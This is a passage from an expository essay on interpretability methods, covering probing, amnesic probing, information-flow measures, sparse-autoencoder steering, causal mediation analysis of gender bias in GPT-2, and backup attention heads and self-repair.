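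A probe estimates P(Z = z | A = a), the probability that property Z has value z given that activation A is a, over the input distribution. This is the most purely probabilistic evidence in interpretability, because the researcher overwrites nothing and every quantity is a frequency across sentences. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer, Joshi and colleagues would accept the claim that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. Some other concept in an earlier layer might cause both the activations and the refusal.

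When Z is a property of the input, such as tense, the formula has no term for the output. Reichenbach and Suppes would also want to know how the activation is related to the output, so a probe for tense provides at most half of a probabilistic argument that the component causes anything.

Much of the early debate was about how large a probe should be. *Pareto Probing* (2020) gives the usual reason for keeping probes simple, that a complex probe may learn to compute the property itself. Hewitt and Liang had proposed a check called selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control version of that task. Such precautions strengthen the evidence that the information is in the activations, but they do not show whether the network uses it.

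### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task in which a chosen property could not help. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard dataset of 392,702 training pairs, they kept 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Since tense never varies in these pairs, it cannot help a network tell an implication from a contradiction. They also trained identical networks on the same number of mixed-tense pairs, then probed both kinds of network for tense on a separate set of sentences. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject is singular, and again for whether the object is singular.

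The probes did about equally well on both kinds of network. In one design, their accuracy on tense was 82.8 per cent after past-tense training and 82.9 per cent after mixed training, where chance is 50. Across four designs and three properties, probe accuracy was never more than 2.6 points lower on the networks that did not need the property than on those that did.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word embeddings, which are vectors for individual words, pretrained on other text. When the researchers started one network from random vectors instead, the accuracy of its tense probe fell from 82 to 61 per cent. But even then, past-tense and mixed training gave nearly the same result.

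The past-tense experiment shows that tense was useless during training, but not that the network ignores it. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still change its answer on a present-tense one, and the researchers did not intervene to find out. Their synthetic experiment is stronger on this point. A network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b, and the researchers inserted the letter c at a random later position in half of the strings. The presence of c varied during training but was irrelevant to the right answer, so a network that let it affect its answers would only have made more mistakes. Probes still detected c well above chance, though less well in networks with fewer units, which suggests that networks with spare capacity keep information they have no use for.

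### Removing a property and measuring the damage

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, added the missing intervention. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it, and removed one property at a time from its last layer:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, say part of speech.
2. Delete from the activations every direction that the probe relies on.
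3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe beats guessing the commonest label by more than a point.
4. Pass the stripped activations to the part of BERT that predicts words, and measure its accuracy.

Deleting directions harms BERT's predictions regardless of what information they contain, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94 per cent of words correctly in this version of the test, in which it could see the words. The table gives accuracies as percentages.

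| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
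| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case. Probes beat guessing by about 25 points at identifying them, yet deleting this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When the test hid the word to be predicted, deleting the information from the middle layers did reduce accuracy.

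The paper's more general claim is that probe accuracy does not correlate with damage. The rank correlation across the six properties is close to zero (p = 0.87), but six is a small sample, and the raw accuracies are hard to compare when guessing scores 11 per cent on one property and 86 on another. After subtracting the guessing baseline from each probe's accuracy, the rank correlation with damage is 0.77. That figure is also unreliable, because ranking the properties by damage gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions deleted. For grammatical relations, deleting random directions did nearly as much damage as deleting the targeted ones. The phrase-boundary result still stands, because one good example is enough to refute the inference from "decodable" to "used".

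Probes are also a poor guide to where in the network a property matters. When the words were visible, probes could identify their coarse part of speech at every layer with over 80 per cent accuracy, but deleting this information did the most harm at layer 11. When the words were hidden, deleting it did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could identify it accurately only towards the end of the network.

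The deletion method removes only what a linear probe can find, and it may also remove other properties that correlate with the intended one. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the procedure with two other ways of deleting a property, and both passed information controls that the original method failed.

Elazar and colleagues describe their method as counterfactual, and their paper's title includes the phrase "amnesic counterfactuals". But they report average accuracy over many words, with and without the deletion. A follower of Dawid could report the same numbers as a comparison of two interventional distributions.

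### Using observed information flow to choose interventions

Neuroscientists have a stronger reason than interpretability researchers to want to rely on observation alone, because interventions on a brain are costly and often irreversible. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019) set out a mathematical framework for tracing information about a chosen variable through a system such as the brain. In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021), Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues adapted the framework to artificial networks, where they could test the intervention targets it identified.

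Call the variable M, for "message". The flow of M through a unit V is

F(V) = max over S of I(M; V | S),

where S ranges over all sets of other units in the same layer, including the empty set. I(M; V | S) is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits by which learning V reduces uncertainty about M once S is known. For a connection leaving V, Venkatesh and colleagues multiply the flow by the size of the connection's weight.

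Taking the maximum solves the problem of the XOR network. H1 alone carries no information about the output, but given H2 it supplies a full bit, so its flow is 1. The copy network remains a problem because the idle unit H3 also supplies a full bit when S is empty.

The experiments used four small networks, each trained 100 times from different random starting weights. One classified artificial data, two used US census records to predict whether a person's income was high or low, and one sorted images of handwritten digits. The first three had one or two hidden layers of three units, and the digit network had five layers of six. The researchers measured the flow of information about the correct label and about a protected attribute, which in the census data was the person's sex. They then deleted connections one at a time and recorded the change in accuracy and in bias, meaning how much the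 output revealed about the protected attribute.

Larger flows tended to go with larger drops, but the strength of the correlation varied by layer and network. For connections leaving the input layer of the three smaller networks, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.77. For connections into their output layers, it never exceeded 0.20. It was below 0.20 in every layer of the digit network, and in that network's last layer, larger flows went with smaller drops.

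The flows were still useful for choosing what to weaken. On the artificial data, gradually weakening the parts with the highest ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by 2. On census data, this worked better than picking parts at random. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore answer yes to the question in their title, which seems fair for networks of this size. But part of the correlation may come from the weights, which a recording of activity would not reveal. The definition is also impossible to apply in full to a large network, since a layer of 1,000 units has 2⁹⁹⁹ sets S to search for each unit.

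### What activates a feature and what the feature does

Most recent work on this question concerns sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that expresses a layer's activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most, which is observational evidence. They also turn features up or down to change what the model writes, which is called steering. A feature named this way may therefore not have the effect its name suggests when someone turns it up.

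Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature an input score and an output score. They listed the 20 tokens that the feature's direction favours most when projected onto the model's vocabulary. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience,", strongly amplified the feature, and measured how much more likely the highest-ranked token on the list became.

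Among 100 features sampled from each layer of two versions of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, few scored high on both measures. In the first half of the network, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero, while in the last third the pattern was reversed. One feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Turning it up moderately has no visible effect, but turning it up further makes the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up produces fluent sentences about a girl's hair. The split plausibly arises because a feature that helps to predict the word "hair" has to be active before the word appears.

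Discarding features with low output scores improved steering, raising the larger model's score on a public benchmark from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The two- to threefold gain claimed in the paper is relative to the lower scores that the benchmark's creators reported. Because the output score comes from an intervention, the improvement shows that a quick intervention on one prompt can predict the results of longer ones.

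Middle layers scored low on both measures. *From Input to Output* (2026) also finds that in middle layers, neither the texts that activate a feature nor the feature's projection onto the vocabulary reliably describes its effect.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested observation more directly. Using four pairings of a model with a sparse autoencoder, they removed single features and checked whether the output moved in the predicted direction. Predictions from a linear probe were right in 17 to 35 per cent of cases, compared with about half for a coin toss. Predictions from the gradient were right in 91 to 97 per cent. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes for a very small change in the feature, and a researcher can calculate it without making the change. The calculation uses the equations of all the later layers,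 however, so the gradient isn't observational evidence.

Even a correct prediction for one prompt may not hold for the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from many prompts on which it was active and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Few features had a consistent effect, and the changes varied most for features involved in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, where the right output differs between prompts. Such a feature can affect the output on every prompt while having little average effect on any particular token, much like H1 in the XOR network.

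Studies of probe directions have given mixed results. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compared the direction that best detects a state with the direction that best changes the model's behaviour. In three model families, the two were 78 to 83 degrees apart, where 90 would mean no overlap. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a probe's confidence about a medical question and the effect of steering on that question (r = −0.002). *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, found that patching worked best at the same layer as the probe in base models, but ten layers later in models trained to follow instructions.

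However, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used 200 questions to fit a direction that predicts whether an answer is correct, then steered along it on 617 others. In Qwen2-7B, the difference between the strongest negative and positive settings was 9.1 percentage points, and control directions had no significant effect. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared whole autoencoders and found a rank correlation of about 0.30 between how interpretable their features were and how well they steered. Observation is therefore a reasonable way to shorten a list of candidates, provided that researchers then test them by intervening.

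### Whether observation can rule a component out

Ravichander and colleagues say that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one. Elazar and colleagues go further, saying that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information. Their claim may hold for a whole layer and a probe that can find any pattern, but it is false for single components. A probe for the XOR network's output would do no better than chance on H1, even though H1 affects the output on every input. To rule out H1 as a carrier of a property, one would have to show that its flow is zero, meaning that it carries no information about the property either alone or jointly with other units.

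An example from Venkatesh and colleagues shows that a unit with zero flow can still be a cause. Suppose M is 0 or 1, another unit W is independently 0 or −2, and the output is the larger of M + W and 0. When W is 0, the output equals M, and when W is −2, the output is 0 whatever M is. W carries no information about M, alone or jointly, but deleting W would make the output equal M on every run. Measuring the flow of information about the output, instead of about M, would detect W. It would not detect a unit that has the same value on every prompt, because such a unit carries no information about anything, but setting that unit to zero might still ruin the output.

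The probabilistic account might still be right if researchers have been conditioning on the wrong variables. If H3 is a slightly imperfect copy of H1, for example, H3 adds no information about the output once H1 is known, but H1 still adds some once H3 is known. A rule that conditions on all other units in the layer would classify both units correctly, and it would also detect H1 in the XOR network.

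This rule rejects too many components, even when no two units are exact copies. In a language model, a layer has thousands of other values at each token. Together these usually identify the prompt, so conditioning on them screens off every component. Conditioning on fewer units might avoid this, but as with the small networks, choosing the right ones requires knowing how the units are connected. Guo and colleagues give a more general argument, proving that for a broad class of response functions, observational scores do not generally determine the effect of an intervention.

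A researcher who knows a network's wiring has little need to search for the right conditioning set, because she can calculate the gradient. Neuroscientists don't have the equations to do this for the brain, so they have much more to gain from a good measure of information flow.

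## Gender bias in GPT-2: does mediation analysis need counterfactuals?

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) was one of the early studies to intervene on a language model's components instead of probing them. It studied gender bias using a method from medical statistics. Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that bypasses it. In the paper's medical example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. A doctor may want to know how much of the drug's effect comes through the aspirin. In a language model, the treatment is an edit to the prompt, and the mediator is a neuron or an attention head.

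Statisticians disagree about whether this division makes sense for patients, because its definition combines what happens to a patient under treatment with what would have happened to the same patient without it. Interpretability researchers adopted the definition, but it does not necessarily raise the same problem for neural networks.

### What the study did and found

GPT-2 is a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Vig and colleagues used five versions, with between 82 million and 1.56 billion parameters. After the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent. They measured bias by dividing the first probability by the second, which gives 0.14 here, where 1 would mean no preference. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5 and 2.4 per cent and raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect of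 the edit is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

Combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions gave 2,873 prompts of this kind. The average total effect ranged from 97 to 225 across the five versions of GPT-2. It was 0.12 in a copy of the small model with random weights, so the bias comes from training.

To measure the part of this effect that passes through a neuron, Vig and colleagues patched the neuron's activation at "man" into the original prompt at "nurse". For attention heads, they used longer prompts, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". They replaced the head's attention weights, which determine how much it draws from each earlier word, rather than its output.

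A few components accounted for most of the effect. In the small model, 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as all 144 together, and the first six the selection procedure picked were in layers 4 and 5. About 4 per cent of the neurons had as large an effect as all of them together, and more than half of these were in the word embeddings and the first layer. The early location of these neurons is less informative than it seems, because replacing every neuron at "nurse", including the embeddings, is the same as changing the word.

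In every version, the effects of individual heads summed to within about 11 per cent of their joint effect. The effects of individual neurons did not add up to their joint effect. In the small model they summed to 4.0, but replacing all neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues call this synergy. Some of it may come from measuring bias as a ratio. For example, two neurons that each triple the ratio have effects of 2 and 2, but together they multiply it by nine, for an effect of 8. But Vig and colleagues report that their findings hold under other measures, including a plain difference in probabilities.

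The result for heads also depends on the choice of prompts. The main analysis excluded prompts on which the edit had a negative total effect, then the quarter of the remaining prompts with the smallest effects. This left 87 of 160 prompts for the small model and raised its average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. The ten heads are therefore the ones that matter on prompts where the model already showed the bias.

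### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let Y(a) be the output measure on input a, and M(a) the component's activation on that input. Call a the treatment and a′ the baseline. Mediation analysis also needs a nested term,

Y(a, M(a′)),

which is the output on input a when the component has the value it would have had on input a′. The table applies the definitions to the earlier example of verb agreement, with "The manager" as the treatment and "The managers" as the baseline. The logit differences for the two prompts were +4 and −3, and the two patched runs gave +1 and −2.

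| Effect | Definition | Manager example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(a) − Y(a′) | 4 − (−3) = 7 |
| Natural direct effect | Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) | 1 − (−3) = 4 |
| Natural indirect effect (Pearl) | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | −2 − (−3) = 1 |
| Indirect effect with the input at treatment | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | 4 − 1 = 3 |

The last two rows are often confused. Pearl's natural indirect effect holds the input at the baseline and gives the component its treatment value. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, call this the pure indirect effect and the last row the total indirect effect. Many later authors use "natural indirect effect" for the last row, and Didelez (2026), in *Why we Should Rethink Causal Mediation, and What to Do Instead*, lets the two inputs swap roles. Here, "natural indirect effect" always means Pearl's version.

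*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) calls the clean input the treatment and the corrupted input the baseline. With that choice, Pearl's natural indirect effect is the denoising effect, and the last row is the noising effect. This match depends on which input one calls the treatment. Vig and colleagues call "man" the treatment, although the "nurse" prompt produces the biased output. Their indirect effect is Pearl's, but their experiment puts a corrupted activation into the clean run, which is noising.

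The direct effect of 4 plus the noising effect of 3 equals the total effect of 7. Replacing the noising effect with Pearl's indirect effect gives a sum of only 5, and the remaining 2 is the interaction. Vig and colleagues found that, for the heads they tested, the direct effect plus Pearl's indirect effect came close to the total, so those heads interacted little with the rest of the network on this measure.

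### What a trial on patients cannot measure

To observe Y(a, M(a′)) in a patient, a doctor would have to withhold the drug, see whether the patient takes aspirin, then give the same patient the drug under the same conditions and enforce the same choice about aspirin. Robins and colleagues call the term a cross-world counterfactual because it assigns two values of the treatment to one person. Giving every combination of drug and aspirin to different groups of patients would show how patients on the drug fare with and without aspirin, but not which of them would have taken aspirin without the drug.

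An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of patient, whom nobody can tell apart. On the drug, the first kind recovers only with aspirin and the second only without it. Off the drug, half of all patients take aspirin. In a trial that assigns both treatments at random, half of the patients on the drug recover, whether or not they get aspirin. The nested term is the recovery rate if everyone took the drug, but only those who would have taken aspirin off the drug took aspirin with it. If those aspirin takers are all of the first kind, everyone recovers. If they are all of the second kind, nobody does. If aspirin use is unrelated to the kind of patient, half recover. As long as the kinds differ in nothing else, all three hypotheses predict the same results in any trial that puts each patient either on the drug or off it, but not both.

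Pearl's mediation formula gives a single answer:

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σₘ E[Y | a, m] P(m | a′).

In the example this is ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, which is correct only under the third hypothesis. The formula assumes cross-world independence, meaning that Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′). Without this assumption, Robins and colleagues can derive only bounds, which run from 0 to 1 with these numbers.

They also give a more realistic case in which the assumption fails. Ivermectin treats river blindness but sometimes provokes an immune reaction that damages the eye. Suppose one group of people can buy it locally, while another takes part in a trial that assigns it at random and has a clinic to treat the reaction. People who are more willing to accept medical care are more likely to take ivermectin if they are outside the trial. If they are in the trial, they are more likely to accept the clinic's treatment,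 which affects their sight. This willingness is therefore a common cause of a person's choice outside the trial and their outcome inside it, but even an experiment that randomised both trial membership and ivermectin would not detect it.

The nested term is still meaningful. Pearl illustrates it with a US court opinion on employment discrimination, where the question was whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Most people understand this question, which changes one variable while keeping the employee's qualifications as they were. But data from patients can't answer such questions without an untestable assumption.

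### Dawid's framework and separable effects

Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, objected that nobody can observe counterfactuals or check assumptions about them, yet a study's conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He argued that counterfactuals are "unnecessary and potentially misleading" for predicting the effects of a treatment. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how patients like hers fare with it and without it, not how a patient who took it would have fared without it. In a talk titled *Causal Inference Isn’t What You Think It Is*, Dawid (2020) suggested renaming the field "assisted decision making".

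His notation adds a label to each probability to show whether someone set the treatment. F_A = ∅ means that nobody intervened on A, and F_A = a means that someone set A to a. The probability of Y when someone sets the treatment to a and the mediator to m is P(Y | F_A = a, F_M = m). Each combination of labels has its own distribution. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, point out that these distributions need not belong to a single probability space, so there is no joint probability for what the same patient would do under two different settings. Didelez concludes that "cross-world quantities cannot be expressed in this framework". She considers this no great loss because she doubts that any practical decision depends on them.

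Richardson and Robins use potential outcomes such as Y(a), but they reject assumptions that link one patient's outcomes under different treatments, and they show that Dawid's theory can be reformulated to match their own graphs. So the important division among statisticians is over whether to allow cross-world quantities, and writing Y(a) doesn't by itself commit anyone to either position.

Dawid's framework has a substitute for the nested term. In 2006, Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti proposed giving treatment a and drawing the mediator at random from its distribution under a′. With suitable background variables, this gives the same formula as Pearl's, without assuming anything about two worlds at once. In the aspirin example, the answer is one half under all three hypotheses, because the draw does not depend on which patient would have taken aspirin. Didelez is not enthusiastic about the idea,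 since it is unclear what such a draw would correspond to in practice.

Robins and colleagues prefer to split the treatment. Their example is a trial of quitting smoking in which the mediator is high blood pressure and the outcome is a heart attack. Suppose that nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other substances in cigarettes do not affect blood pressure. Then someone who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes has the exposure of a smoker and the blood pressure of a non-smoker. Writing N for nicotine and O for the other substances,

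Y(smoking, M(not smoking)) = Y(N = 0, O = 1).

The right-hand side involves only one world, and researchers could test a prediction about it by giving people nicotine-free cigarettes. Robins and colleagues call such effects separable. Nobody has to intervene on blood pressure, but the treatment must have parts that act along different routes. Didelez gives the example of a drug that fails this requirement because its active ingredient also causes the side effect that makes patients stop taking it. Reformulating the drug can't remove the side effect and keep the benefit.

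### Storing the activation and running the network again

In a network, the nested term is what a patching test measures. Call the head's stored activation from "The managers" m*. By the time of the second run, on "The manager", m* is a known list of numbers, so the result is

P(Y | F_A = a, F_M = m*),

which is an ordinary joint intervention on the prompt and the head. A follower of Dawid can accept that setting the head to these numbers on this prompt gives a logit difference of +1, and need not say anything about what the head would have done. Over many prompts, m* becomes a rule: set the head to the value it has on the plural version of the same prompt. Statisticians already study treatments that depend on recorded information about the patient, so this adds nothing new to the framework.

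Didelez describes a rough counterpart in medicine, a crossover design by Imai and colleagues. Each patient first receives one treatment while the researchers record the mediator, then receives the other treatment while they hold the mediator at its recorded value. The design assumes that patients respond the same way in both periods and that the first treatment has no lasting effect. Didelez objects that these assumptions amount to turning back time. For a network, both assumptions are true, because the weights are the same in the second run and nothing remains of the first except what the researcher stored.

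The argument also requires the forward pass to be deterministic. Suppose a network takes an input bit A and flips a fair coin R. A hidden unit computes M = A XOR R, and the output is Y = M XOR R. The two uses of R cancel, so the output always equals A. Take a = 1 and a′ = 0. The first run, on input 0, stores M, which equals R. The second run, on input 1, sets M to that stored value. If the second run uses the same R, the output is R XOR R = 0 every time, which correctly shows that the whole effect of the input passes through M. If the network flips the coin again, the output is 0 only half the time, because the new flip may not match the one that produced the stored activation. The researcher would have to record R as well and set it in the second run, which would again be an ordinary intervention. GPT-2's forward pass contains no coin flips, so the stored activation is enough, but the problem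 returns when a model samples its own text.

In a network, one can also measure the difference between the nested term and the random substitute of 2006. The nested term uses the activation from each prompt's own matched partner, while the substitute uses the activation from a randomly chosen corrupted prompt. If the patients in the aspirin example were prompts, the first method would show that either all of them recover or none do, and the second would always give a recovery rate of one half. The two methods can give different results whenever a component's activation carries information about the particular prompt that later layers combine with other information.

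Patching can also be described as a separable effect. The network is given two copies of the prompt, one that goes only to the head being tested and one that goes to everything else. In normal operation the copies are identical, just as nicotine and the other contents of an ordinary cigarette always come together. In the patched run, the head's copy is "The managers" and the other is "The manager". In medicine this approach would often fail, because an effect of the treatment may influence both the mediator and the outcome, and it can't have two values in one patient. Lower layers of a language model also influence both the head and the parts of the network that bypass it, but the researcher computes those layers once for each prompt, so they can have both values.

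Mediation analysis of a forward pass therefore does not need counterfactuals, as long as any noise is recorded. Researchers who accept counterfactuals can still use them and will get the same numbers. The usual objections to counterfactuals are also much weaker here. Dawid (2014) counts "deterministic functional relationships" among the extra ingredients that his approach avoids, but researchers don't have to assume these relationships in a network.

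### Can anyone check a counterfactual about a single prompt?

Vig and colleagues noted this advantage in 2020, writing that one can observe the same sentence under any intervention. Joshi and colleagues are more cautious. They hold that ablation and patching support claims about average effects over a set of prompts, but that claims about what the model would have done on the same prompt under an unobserved intervention "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". One of their examples is the claim that a set of components S was necessary for the output on a prompt x₀, which in their notation means that setting S to zero changes that output.

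That claim seems easy to check by running x₀ again with S set to zero. Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals has three steps: infer the external variables from the evidence, change the equation for the variable in question, and compute the result. With patients, the first step requires untestable assumptions. In a network, the only external variable is the prompt, which the researcher typed and so doesn't need to infer. The other two steps are a patching run. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching coincides with a counterfactual. It always does if the forward pass is deterministic and the activation is specified.

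They are right that averages are not enough, since H1 in the XOR network had no average effect even though it mattered on every input. But a researcher who runs a patching experiment computes the effect on each input before averaging, so the individual results are missing only if she leaves them out of her report.

Joshi and colleagues also make the fair point that a necessity claim must specify what stays fixed. After setting S to zero, a researcher can let later components respond or hold them at their original values, and the two choices may give different answers. "The output would have been different without S" is therefore ambiguous until she chooses, but she can still run either version.

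Three parts of their argument survive. The first is that a correct counterfactual about one prompt implies nothing about the next.

The second concerns variables that are not activations. A researcher may want to say that the model would have written "he" if it had represented the nurse as male. But the network's equations have no variable for "represents the nurse as male", and many different activations might count as doing so. She has to choose one, and the validity of the counterfactual depends on that choice. Vig and colleagues took theirs from "The man said that". This changes the person's gender, but it also removes the occupation, so a head that responds to occupations could have an indirect effect for that reason alone. Patching from "The woman said that" would help to separate the two. Joshi and colleagues make the general point with sentiment and topic. If the two always change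 together in the data, no method can show which of them a direction in activation space represents, and more runs on the same prompts won't help.

The third is uniqueness. Ten heads matched the effect of all 144, but that does not make them *the* mechanism of gender bias in GPT-2, since a different set might do as well. Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a separate requirement from necessity, which seems right. They are less careful about the distinction in their pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, which counts phrases such as "the circuit" as counterfactual language. They found that about half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence, but some of that gap must be about uniqueness rather than what would have happened on a particular run. Each alternative set of heads is as easy to test as the first, but there are more than 700 trillion ways to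 choose ten heads from 144.

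## Backup attention heads in GPT-2, and dependence that does not carry along a chain

A component can contribute to an output and still seem not to matter when a researcher removes it, because something else compensates. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, the model with 144 attention heads in which Vig and colleagues found their ten heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3 per cent of such sentences, and the average difference was 3.56.

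Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads, which they called a circuit. Together these heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Heads in the early and middle layers detect that "John" has occurred before. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 pass this on to three name mover heads, which therefore attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The name movers are L9H6 (head 6 of layer 9), L9H9 and L10H0. Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to.

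To find the name movers, the researchers measured each head's direct effect on the logits, the part of its influence that does not pass through other heads. They replaced the head's activation with the one from a sentence with three unrelated names and kept all other heads at their values on the original sentence.

To check whether they had missed any name movers, they removed all three known ones at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They measured direct effects again with the name movers gone and found other heads writing the right name to the output. They selected the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name movers. Four of the eight already behaved much like name movers before the removal. The others attended to both names equally or mainly to the subject.

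The backups also showed that a circuit can reproduce a behaviour without fully explaining it. The circuit alone achieved 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. But if a model contained two identical circuits, either of which was enough, one alone would also pass a test of whether it reproduces the behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, completeness, which requires that removing any subset of the circuit's heads give the same result in the circuit as in the full model. Their circuit passed when they chose the subsets at random or by function. But when they searched for the subsets that made the two results differ most, the gap reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference.

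Their account of the mechanism correctly predicted that, if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7 to 23 per cent, while adding one about John did not raise it.

### Two sufficient causes, or one cause and a reserve

Philosophers distinguish two ways an effect can fail to depend on its cause. In overdetermination, two causes both operate and either would have been enough, as when Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment. In preemption, one cause produces the effect and another would have produced it if the first had not, as when Billy throws only if Suzy doesn't. Mueller classes the backup heads as a case of preemption.

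In a small network, units H1 and H2 both copy the input X, and the output is H1 OR H2. The clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0. Putting H1's corrupted value into the clean run leaves the output at 1, because H2 is still 1, so the noising effect is 0. Putting H1's clean value into the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1, so the denoising effect is 1 and the interaction is −1. If the output is instead H1 AND H2, the noising effect is 1, the denoising effect is 0, and the interaction is +1.

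In the preemption case, H1 copies X as before, but a reserve unit R replaces H2. R is 1 only when X is 1 and H1 is 0. The output is H1 OR R.

| Network | H1: noising | H1: denoising | H1: interaction | Other unit: noising | Other unit: denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| H1 with a reserve | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Patching H1 gives the same results in the OR network as in the network with a reserve, so it can't distinguish the two. Denoising the other unit can, because it detects H2 in the OR network but not R in the network with a reserve. R is 0 in both ordinary runs, so patching it changes nothing.

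Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by ablating active components and injecting high activations into inactive ones. Injecting a 1 into R would show what R can do, but R never takes that value unless someone has already interfered with H1. Mueller also writes that simple ablation would find the preempting cause and miss only the reserve. That is true when the reserve is weaker than the preempting cause, but here the reserve is a full substitute, so ablating H1 has no effect and the test misses both.

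### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups resulted from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so favours networks with redundant parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) later found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which they reported in *The Hydra Effect*. They used prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced a whole attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In one example, replacing layer 18's output substantially increased layer 20's contribution to the model's preferred answer. The other attention layers hardly changed, while some later layers that had been lowering the answer's score now lowered it less.

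McGrath and colleagues expected the effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct contribution, since removal might also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the effect was smaller.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network have compensated for the other 0.3. They tested Pythia-1B, an open model, on a million tokens and found some self-repair for many heads, mostly in later layers. It was seldom complete, and it varied so much from token to token that averages were not very informative. On some tokens it exceeded the head's lost direct contribution,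 so the model did better without the head.

Some of this compensation comes from rescaling rather than from a reserve component. Before computing the logits, a language model divides its final activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually makes this measure smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains, including other heads' support for the right token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for possibly 30 per cent of self-repair. The comparison with Billy does not fit here, because no other component has taken over the head's function. But the counterfactual test is affected in the same way, since the output depends less on the head than the head's own contribution would suggest.

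### Why noising and denoising rank heads differently

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, by Sankaran Vaidyanathan and colleagues, traces several of these problems to the interaction term. Its starting point is the identity

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction,

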